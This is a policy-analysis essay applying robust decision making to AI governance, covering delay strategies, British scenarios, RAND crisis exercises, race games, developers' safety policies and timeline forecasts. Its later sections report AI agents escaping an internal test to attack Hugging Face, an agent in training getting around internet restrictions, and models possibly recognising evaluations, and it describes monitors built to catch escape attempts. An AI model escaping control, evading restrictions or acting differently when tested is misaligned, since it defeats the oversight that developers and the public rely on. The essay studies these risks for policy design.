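| Wait two years, then allow | 1.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait two years, allow only if safe | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow now | 0 | 100.8 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, waiting two years and then allowing agents regardless does little better than allowing them now. The strategy with a safety check does best, with a largest regret of 1.2. So most of the benefit comes from being willing to stop after the delay and being able to tell when to stop.

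The table assumes the check never fails. If unsafe agents might pass it, the table needs another future in which the checked delay has a regret of 100, and the minimax regret choice is again a permanent ban. By expected value, the checked delay still beats the ban as long as the chance of ending up with unsafe agents is below about 0.8%. For someone who puts the danger of allowing agents now at 5%, the extra work and the check together would have to remove about 84% of that danger.

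A government could instead let agents into only part of the economy. Sytsma found that growth improved only slightly in simulations where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but by more than 25 percentage points a year by 2045 where they made up at least 90%. This seems to favour a delay over a permanent cap, though he didn't test a cap. The simulations with mostly AI researchers also tended to have cheaper or more productive agents, which would raise growth in any case. The largest gains come from agents doing research and multiplying, much the same process that Amodei fears could outrun human control. Restriction may therefore sacrifice the most growth in the same futures where allowing agents is most dangerous.

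In his November essay, Amodei also called for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a very uncertain model, but both delays are much shorter than a year or two. At Sytsma's rate of about 5% of annual GDP per month, a five-month delay would cost about a quarter of a year's output.

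Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doesn't think a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China. If he is right, a country that slowed down alone would lose its lead before finishing the work. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei has also said that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips.

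## National AI strategies tested against scenarios

Sytsma could compare 81 automation packages because he had an economic model that a computer could run thousands of times. A national AI strategy also has to account for rival governments, powerful companies and AI systems that might escape control, and there is no accepted model of how they would all behave. Governments and research groups therefore usually write a few scenarios by hand and ask people how well a strategy would work in each.

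### Five British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios that British officials can use to test their policies. The office built its original set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made $2^5 = 32$ combinations. It then checked the outcomes in pairs and eliminated the combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

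For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and split one of the uncertainties in two. The six uncertainties are now how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. In the mildest scenario, Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected. In the most extreme, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every intellectual task and has hidden goals.

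The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, and it leaves British policy out of them so that each department can test its own. It says departments have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, but the foreword and summary of its report give no example of a policy that changed as a result.

With only five scenarios, it can be hard to tell why a policy fails. Take-Off combines extreme capability with an arms race, neglected safety and widespread job losses. If a department's policy fails there, it can't tell which of these was responsible, because no other scenario has the same capability with better security. The scenarios also generally assume that people adopt AI more widely as it becomes more capable, though the office accepts that they might not. Criminals could have very capable AI before hospitals and power companies adopt it to defend themselves,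 but a cyber security team would have to write that scenario itself.

The range of the scenarios matters too, as it did for Louisiana's coast. Even the lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than today's. That may well be right for 2030, but a policy could do well in all five scenarios and still waste money if progress stopped.

### RAND's simulated crises

RAND's Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) exercises test how people react to a crisis. In each exercise, 10 to 16 players spend two hours advising the US president, usually playing senior security officials. A facilitator presents an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider. Three reports that share the title *Infinite Potential* each describe one crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025; Smith,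 Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025; Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

| Crisis | Runs | What happens | What the players' advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a \$200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then a US company claims to have it and asks for government support | Whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, and how much time there was to act |
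| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and investigators later trace it to AI agents that nobody controls | Who was responsible |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Whether AI transforms biological threats or only amplifies them, and whether to restrict AI models or go after particular attackers |

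Robust decision making (RDM) tests the same strategy against different futures. RAND's 20 runs covered only three crises, because RAND mostly changed the players rather than the scenario. The players discussed courses of action for the crisis they were given and didn't compare complete national strategies.

In Robot Insurgency, the players first had to advise the president without knowing who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and want to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in a broad coalition. If AI agents were acting on their own, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The players thought these responses were incompatible, so they asked for a faster way to identify the attacker. The groups' discussions were roughly equivalent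 to computer-based scenario discovery.

The exercises produced lists of things to prepare rather than a revised strategy. The Robot Insurgency players wanted ways to shut down particular machines, backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China. The 119 participants in Viral Uplift gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Nobody has tested whether these measures would help. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the simulated crisis with some of the capabilities or response plans already in place, which would be much closer to an RDM test. They intend to judge which policies are best only after many more runs.

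The results also depend on who plays. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former government officials. RAND's Girven describes the exercises as evidence about "the human side of AGI policy", which seems right, but they are much weaker evidence about how AI would behave.

Intelligence Rising, an older role-playing exercise about possible AI futures, has the same limitation. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games held over four years. They report that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. But these patterns come from a simulated world and partly reflect its designers' assumptions, which playing more games wouldn't test.

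### Steps worth taking in every future

The Robot Insurgency players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They called these "no-regret" options, which included strengthening cyber defences, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing AI strategy documents and sets out six archetypal strategies for the United States. Its summary doesn't describe testing the six in a common set of scenarios or choosing one. The paper concludes with several no-regret steps that could serve as a foundation for a comprehensive strategy.

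If $a_0$ means doing nothing, a step $a$ is no-regret compared with doing nothing when

$$U(a,s) \ge U(a_0,s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

A step dominates doing nothing if it is no worse in any future and better in at least one. Few steps meet this standard once their drawbacks are counted. For example, isolating a data centre interrupts the services that depend on it, which is worse than doing nothing if the attackers were never inside.

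A step can also be better than doing nothing but worse than another use of the same money. Suppose a backup communications system is worth 3 units in every future. For the same price, the government could hire a team to trace attacks, which would be worth 8 units if the source of an attack is unclear and nothing otherwise. The backup system is no-regret compared with doing nothing, but it has a regret of 5 units if the source of an attack is unclear, because the team would have been worth more.

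No-regret steps are a sensible place for a divided government to start, but they won't settle the disagreement in Two Moonshots. Some players wanted to accelerate American AI and others wanted an understanding with China, and their recommendations were incompatible.

### Writing a future in which the policy works

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes an easier test. Anyone who recommends a policy should be able to write at least one plausible scenario in which it makes the world better:

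$$U(a,s) > U(a_0,s) \quad \text{for at least one } s \in S$$

A policy that fails this test is no better than doing nothing in any plausible future, so rejecting it loses little. A policy that passes may still be bad, as the group acknowledges, because it may help in one future and do harm in all the others.

The group still thinks many proposals would fail. Retraining has helped workers displaced by earlier technologies, for instance, but workers displaced by AI may have nothing to retrain for if it can also do the new jobs. "Beat China" is incomplete as a strategy unless its supporters can explain what the United States would do with a one-year lead. Legal liability might discourage a company from releasing a dangerous product, but it would probably have less effect on a company that was using a powerful system internally, didn't know whether the system was safe, and had a Chinese rival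 two months behind.

The group also found a problem in its own plan while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has AI that writes software better than any human. It realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match. Of the exercises here, this one has the clearest record of a scenario changing a strategy. One scenario was enough because the missing step would have mattered in almost any future with such a pause.

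The AI Futures Project warns that writing scenarios in this much detail can mislead, because people tend to overrate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine, and writers can gain confidence in a story while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. To counter this, it recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and favouring policies that would work in most of them. This is a test of robustness, and it is more demanding than finding one scenario in which a policy succeeds.

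### Planning from bad cases

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that Washington should be ready for events involving AI as disruptive as the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, whether or not its leaders expect fast AI progress. American policymakers could see many of the forces behind those earlier events beforehand, but they mostly hadn't planned for the most challenging events those forces could produce, and had to revise their strategies in a hurry.

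This kind of preparation doesn't require knowing when AGI will arrive. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* points out that nobody may be able to tell exactly when a company has reached AGI, but that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries regardless.

Chorev and Predd's position is more moderate than a literal reading of "assume the worst," which would mean maximin. A strict maximin planner would ignore any benefit that didn't improve the worst case, but they also want practical steps that make the United States more competitive. Their examples mainly support adding difficult futures to the scenario set, and the government would still need a rule for deciding how much to spend on preparing for them.

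Suppose a crisis would cause 100 units of damage, and a response plan costing 1 unit would reduce that damage by 40. Maximin favours the plan. So does minimax regret, because an unneeded plan wastes 1 unit, while lacking one in a crisis loses 39. Expected value favours the plan if the chance of a crisis is above 2.5%.

If the same protection cost 30, it would still be the maximin choice, because losing 90 in a crisis is better than losing 100. It would not be the minimax regret choice, because the government would waste 30 if no crisis came and gain only 10 if one did. It would have the better expected value only if the chance of a crisis were above 75%. Assuming the worst is therefore good advice for cheap preparations but much less convincing for expensive ones, such as duplicating critical infrastructure. Most of the Day After requests for plans would probably be cheap to meet.

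People can also disagree about which case is the worst. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups were already planning for a bad outcome, so telling them to assume the worst wouldn't have reduced their disagreement.

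### Riding out the race

An all-out race to AGI is most attractive to a government that expects the winner to gain a large and lasting advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy meant to work whether or not that expectation is right. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and keep its long-term options open. It would not try to win the race or slow AI development.

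The argument draws on the Cold War. Once each superpower had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, neither could expect to win by striking first. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's early lead in AI would have less reason to panic about coming second.

The stated priority is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. This implies robust satisficing, with avoiding disaster as the minimum. It also implies keeping options open, as in Lempert and Collins's lake study. Minimax regret could lead to a different choice, as these invented payoffs for the United States show.

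| Strategy | First mover's lead fades | Lead lasts, and racing would win it | Lead lasts, and the rival wins anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 90 | 5 |
| Rideout | 65 | 40 | 40 |

If any outcome below 30 is a disaster, Rideout avoids disaster in all three futures and racing in only two. Maximin also favours Rideout, whose worst outcome is 40, compared with 5 for racing. But Rideout's largest regret is 50, in the future where racing would have won a lasting lead, while racing's largest regret is 35. A government that used minimax regret would therefore race, because it would care about missing that victory, whereas Frelinger and Mueller care mainly about surviving.

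Their case depends on the two entries of 40, which assume that a resilient country can live with a rival's lasting lead. If resilience failed and both entries fell to 5, Rideout would avoid disaster only if the lead faded, and racing would also do better on satisficing. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from leads that reinforce themselves, and warns that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that make an early lead decisive. RAND is more encouraging in a separate paper on resilience, where it argues that lasting success depends less on how countries develop AI models than on how they deploy them. That paper draws on civil defence and on post-2001 preparations for terrorism.

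The table also leaves out the danger that a country's own AI escapes control. Including that danger would weaken the case for racing, but Rideout doesn't slow development either, so it would have to rely on resilience against this danger too. RAND could test part of the strategy by running Two Moonshots again with the Rideout measures already in place and seeing whether players still felt pressure to race.

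### Too many combinations to write by hand

Scenarios can cover every combination of answers when there are only a few questions. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* builds eight worlds from three questions, which covers every combination if each question has two answers. The British scenarios use six uncertainties on a five-point scale, which makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible combinations. Even if nine in ten of these were implausible, the five written scenarios would be a tiny sample of the rest.

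Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, has reviewed several attempts to deal with this problem. In one, a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, the uncertainties could combine in 486 ways, too many to work through, so they mostly examined each uncertainty separately. But uncertainties can interact, as they did in the Inland Empire's water plan. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if making it safe turned out to be easy.

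Kilian and colleagues used 14 uncertainties, which could combine in more than 15 million ways. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios that represented clusters of the experts' forecasts. As Convergence Analysis notes, the scenarios are only as reliable as those forecasts. Planners turn to scenarios largely because experts disagree about AI and their forecasts are unreliable, so scenarios built from such forecasts have much of the same problem.

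Supporters of RDM have proposed simulating the combinations instead. In one version, a computer model would represent governments, companies and other groups as agents that follow their own rules and react to each other. Analysts would then put a strategy through the usual RDM steps in tens of thousands of futures. If each run took a second, a computer could test a strategy in all 15,625 British combinations in under four and a half hours, while two-hour exercises would take more than 31,000 hours.

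A 2026 proposal called for a free model that policy institutes could adapt to their own plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and worried that the institutes might not have time to use it.

### Models of AI politics

One objection is that nobody knows what to put in the model. In a river model, many of the links between actions and outcomes are physical, since water that enters a reservoir has to stay there, evaporate or leave. No similar law predicts how China would react if the United States paused AI development. Smith and colleagues see unknown relationships like this one as a reason to run exercises. Convergence Analysis similarly doubts that a diagram like the one by Clarke and colleagues, which links 26 factors to the risk of an existential catastrophe, can capture events that are both complex and unprecedented.

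Thousands of runs of a bad model could easily be worse than five thoughtful stories, because the numbers would look more reliable than they were. But the stories also rest on theories about how governments and companies behave. In Take-Off, for example, competition between the United States and China leads developers to neglect safety. A simulation can include that theory in some futures and its opposite in others, as RAND did with Congress's response to a terrorist attack.

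A simulation can vary only what its designers thought of, but players in a crisis exercise can propose options nobody planned for, such as a back channel to China. Exercises therefore seem better suited to finding options and uncertainties, and simulations to working out how they combine.

Some researchers have begun to model parts of the problem. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to analyse the race. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses several versions of the race as games. It also includes risks, such as misuse and misalignment, that accumulate and could make cooperation worthwhile.

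A much simpler game, with invented payoffs, shows how this could happen. Two countries each choose to race or hold back, and each country that races creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by $c$. The table gives one country's payoffs.

| Its choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | $-c$ |
| Race | $5 - c$ | $1 - 2c$ |

If the danger $c$ is below 1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Between 1 and 2, each wants to race only if the other doesn't. Above 2, each prefers to hold back whatever the other does. Two advisers can therefore agree on what to do if they put the danger at 3 and 30, but not if they put it at 0.5 and 1.5.

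The same game can represent Rideout. Suppose resilience reduces the payoff from racing alone from $5 - c$ to $3.5 - c$, and raises the payoff from holding back against a racer from $-c$ to $1 - c$. Each country then prefers to hold back whenever $c$ is above 0.5, a quarter of the danger required without resilience.

An analyst could sample thousands of values for these payoffs and look for the conditions in which each strategy fails. This would be a real RDM analysis, but its model would treat each of the two countries as a single actor that always follows its interests, leaving out companies, elections and impulsive leaders. The AI Futures Project accepts that governments and companies sometimes fail to act in their own interests, and asks scenario writers to explain such failures, but a modeller would have to turn those explanations into rules.

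No published model appears to combine these parts and test national AI strategies across thousands of political futures. Sytsma's study of automation is still the only full RDM study of AI policy.

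## AI developers' safety policies as adaptive plans

Several AI developers have frontier safety policies that resemble adaptive plans. In such a policy, a company lists dangerous things that a future model might be able to do and describes how it will respond. The triggers are capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The signposts are evaluations, which test what a model can do, and the prepared actions are safeguards such as tighter security or restricted access.

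An AI developer builds the hazard it monitors, designs the tests, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and loses money if it has to wait. The Environment Agency, by contrast, doesn't cause the sea to rise and has no commercial reason to misread the tide gauges.

The policies are still more specific than many government frameworks. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, looked at four, including the EU's AI Act, and found that all allow for changes but don't specify what information would lead to them. They don't think this is necessarily a mistake, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits.

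### A threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The worry is that such AI could speed up progress so much that other dangers develop very quickly. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

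If $g$ is the pace of progress, the second test requires

$$g \ge 2\,\max(g_{\text{expected}},\; g_{\text{fastest}})$$

Here $g_{\text{expected}}$ is the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and $g_{\text{fastest}}$ is the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold.

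| Part of the plan | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
| Signposts | The pace of AI progress, and how much of its researchers' work models can do |
| Trigger | Double the earlier pace, or full replacement of researchers at competitive cost |
| Anthropic's planned actions | Log and monitor all critical AI development, assess models' alignment, pursue ambitious security research, publish risk reports with outside review |
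| Actions recommended for the whole industry | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor company insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

None of the planned actions is to stop training. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

The trigger has also changed twice since February. The February version described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress itself. In July it added that AI tools don't meet the trigger if they only offset a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress without the tools would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year, and the tools bring it back to ninefold, they have doubled the pace without meeting the trigger. Anthropic argues that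 a steady trend may just be continuing. However, if the slowdown then ended and the tools still doubled the pace, progress would jump to 81-fold a year with no further automation.

### The pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

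The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for a strong safety argument, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. It does not promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, or if it can't tell how good those safeguards are.

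The new triggers therefore depend on signposts inside other companies, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to assess them. Suppose two developers adopt the same rule and both would be glad to hold back. Each waits for strong evidence that the other has contained the risk, neither gets it, and both keep going. Evaluators working inside each company could supply some of that evidence, so they would be useful even if they never found a dangerous model.

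The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In April Anthropic stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026), but a rival deciding whether to slow down learns very little from that.

Much of the new policy consists of public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists it as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was clear and testable, but the policy would not have required a delay if the company had missed it.

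### Saturated tests and shrinking margins

A test stops being useful as a signpost once models solve nearly all of it. If one model solves 39 of 40 tasks and the next solves all 40, the second could be slightly better or far better. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

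This amounts to using a lower trigger that is easier to read, much as a flood planner might start work on a barrier early. A lower trigger makes sense for a report, which wastes little effort if the danger turns out to be small. A company would find such a trigger much harder to accept for a long pause in training.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, a problem flood planners don't face when they measure sea level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

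Even an accurate test can give its warning too late. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so that the tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. If effective compute grows by a factor of $G$ a year and the safeguards take $L$ years to build, the margin has to be at least

$$b = G^{L}$$

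| Growth in a year | How long a sixfold margin lasts | Margin needed if safeguards take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 9-fold |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 81-fold |

These growth rates come from the policy's example and aren't measurements. If the pace of progress doubled, developers would have half as long to prepare, just when the research threshold required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates, because it didn't think the science of evaluations could support a precise number. That was probably right, but outsiders can no longer check whether the warning would come early enough.

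OpenAI had to apply a capability threshold while its safeguards were still changing. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its safety policy, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level, and two days later the company began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

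Here a written level did come with a prepared response. But restricting customers' access doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes from an internal test, as OpenAI's agents had done in July when they attacked Hugging Face.

### Who can move the trigger

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. It publishes every version with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least compare them.

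Comparing versions of a policy doesn't always show whether a change made it stricter. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as a team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need, but the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model that helped experts a great deal without replacing a specialist could cross only the old threshold, while one that replaced the specialists for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 could cross only the new one.

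An adaptive plan is supposed to change, and the Thames planners moved their deadlines too. A centimetre of sea-level rise meant the same thing in 2023 as in 2012, so anyone could see what had changed. But AI companies often have to change the measure itself, and an honest correction can look the same as a change made for the company's convenience.

An earlier case shows why the timing of a policy change matters. Anthropic promised to define the evaluations for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025 as unnecessary complexity. When it released Claude 4 Opus soon afterwards, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Developers could avoid some of this suspicion by applying a looser threshold only to models they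 start training after the change.

### Pauses without written triggers

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models it was preparing for release. In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Both pauses seem to have been reactions to what agents had done, rather than to a test score crossing a threshold. OpenAI said it would resume training after the second pause once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which gives outsiders nothing measurable to check.

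The incidents did lead to some clearer triggers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced monitoring designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. These systems are more like the simulated manager on the Colorado River, because they act without anyone first having to persuade others that action is needed. However, they can only stop what the monitoring detects, and they don't determine whether a company should train its next model.

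In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern prompted the delay. The company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training and gave itself more time to meet it. Nine months earlier, it had dropped the pledge that might have required a delay, so this one was voluntary.

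The six-week delay wasn't trivial, since Mathur puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had listed its shares only 11 days before the announcement, and having to answer to shareholders may make it harder to keep to voluntary delays.

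Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. The trigger is unusually clear because it depends on a date rather than a disputed score. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has suggested for legislation, and it helps only if the company can find serious problems within two weeks and is willing to wait longer when it does.

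These pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time for safety, but weak evidence that written triggers make them do it, since the pauses came after public incidents or at executives' discretion. The policies may still have helped by giving the companies staff and monitoring that made a pause easier to carry out. Anthropic seems to see a gap here too, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate policy framework on the pace of development, due in the same month as the postponed training.

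### A registry of planned responses

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies robust decision making to these policies. Mengesha argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and paid too little attention to how they would coordinate with governments and infrastructure operators if prevention failed. He calls this a robustness gap. Even if safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each serious incident, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent incidents would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

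His paper, published in March, says the policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are not in place. That description was already out of date for Anthropic, which had loosened its commitment in February. The change strengthens his case for planning for failure, but it also suggests that companies may not follow the responses he wants them to write down.

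Mengesha points out that the policies treat each hazard separately and have no explicit triggers for some mixed cases, including AI agents that commit crimes on a large scale and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but doesn't then improve itself. The July attack was a case of this general kind. It ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

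He thinks companies underinvest in this kind of preparation because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. A company that delays a model loses customers, while its rivals gain from the safer environment. Vague plans also leave executives more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. A precise trigger can also embarrass a company if it sets off a false alarm, which makes people take the next one less seriously, or if it fails to go off, which lets harm build up.

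His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. For each one, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file the action they would take, what would trigger it and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then compare the filings to find gaps and conflicts before an emergency. For example, in an attack by escaped agents, a cloud provider might plan to cut off the agents' computers when the developer asks, while the developer plans to keep them running to trace the damage.

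Governments already use scenarios to test their own policies, but the registry would also show each party what the others intend to do. This matters because people invest less in preventing a disaster when they don't know what threshold would trigger it and can't rely on others to act. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold.

To make the filings credible, companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. If acting costs $C$ and the authority has a probability $q$ of proving that the trigger was met, a bond of size $B$ gives a company reason to act only if

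$$qB > C$$

If a delay would cost \$500 million and the authority could prove its case half the time, the bond would have to be more than \$1 billion. A company could respond by filing a trigger so high or so vague that it would never have to act. Mengesha would therefore also reward the quality of the plans, for instance with easier access to government contracts. But someone would have to judge that quality, and the companies would have a strong incentive to influence the judges.

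He acknowledges several of these dangers, including companies that file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out. His minimum version has no bonds and needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. This seems worth trying because it would require few resources and could expose incompatible plans even if nobody enforced them. Because filings would be dated, they would also show when a company had rewritten its trigger just as a model was about to reach it.

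## AI funding when timelines are disputed

The example so far has assumed that a funder gives its whole budget to either urgent or patient AI safety work. A developer either trains its next model or waits, but real funders make many grants and can divide their money between the two kinds of work. To choose the shares, a funder has to decide which AI arrival dates to plan for.

### Forecasts as a scenario set

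In 2026, forecasters published dates more than twenty years apart.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Not clearly stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AGI | Median of 2050 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

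AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April medians, the earlier from Daniel Kokotajlo and the later from Eli Lifland. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a stronger system, so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

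The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the study's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecasts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

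The forecasts are about different events, but that explains only part of the gap. White-collar automation is fairly close to the panel's definition of AGI, and the AI Futures Project's lowest figure for 2027 alone is well above 20%.

In August the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, but a funder also has to plan for slowdowns. If the funder sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival before 2028, the range of 35% to 65% falls to about 25% to 46%.

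The November forecast relies heavily on a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

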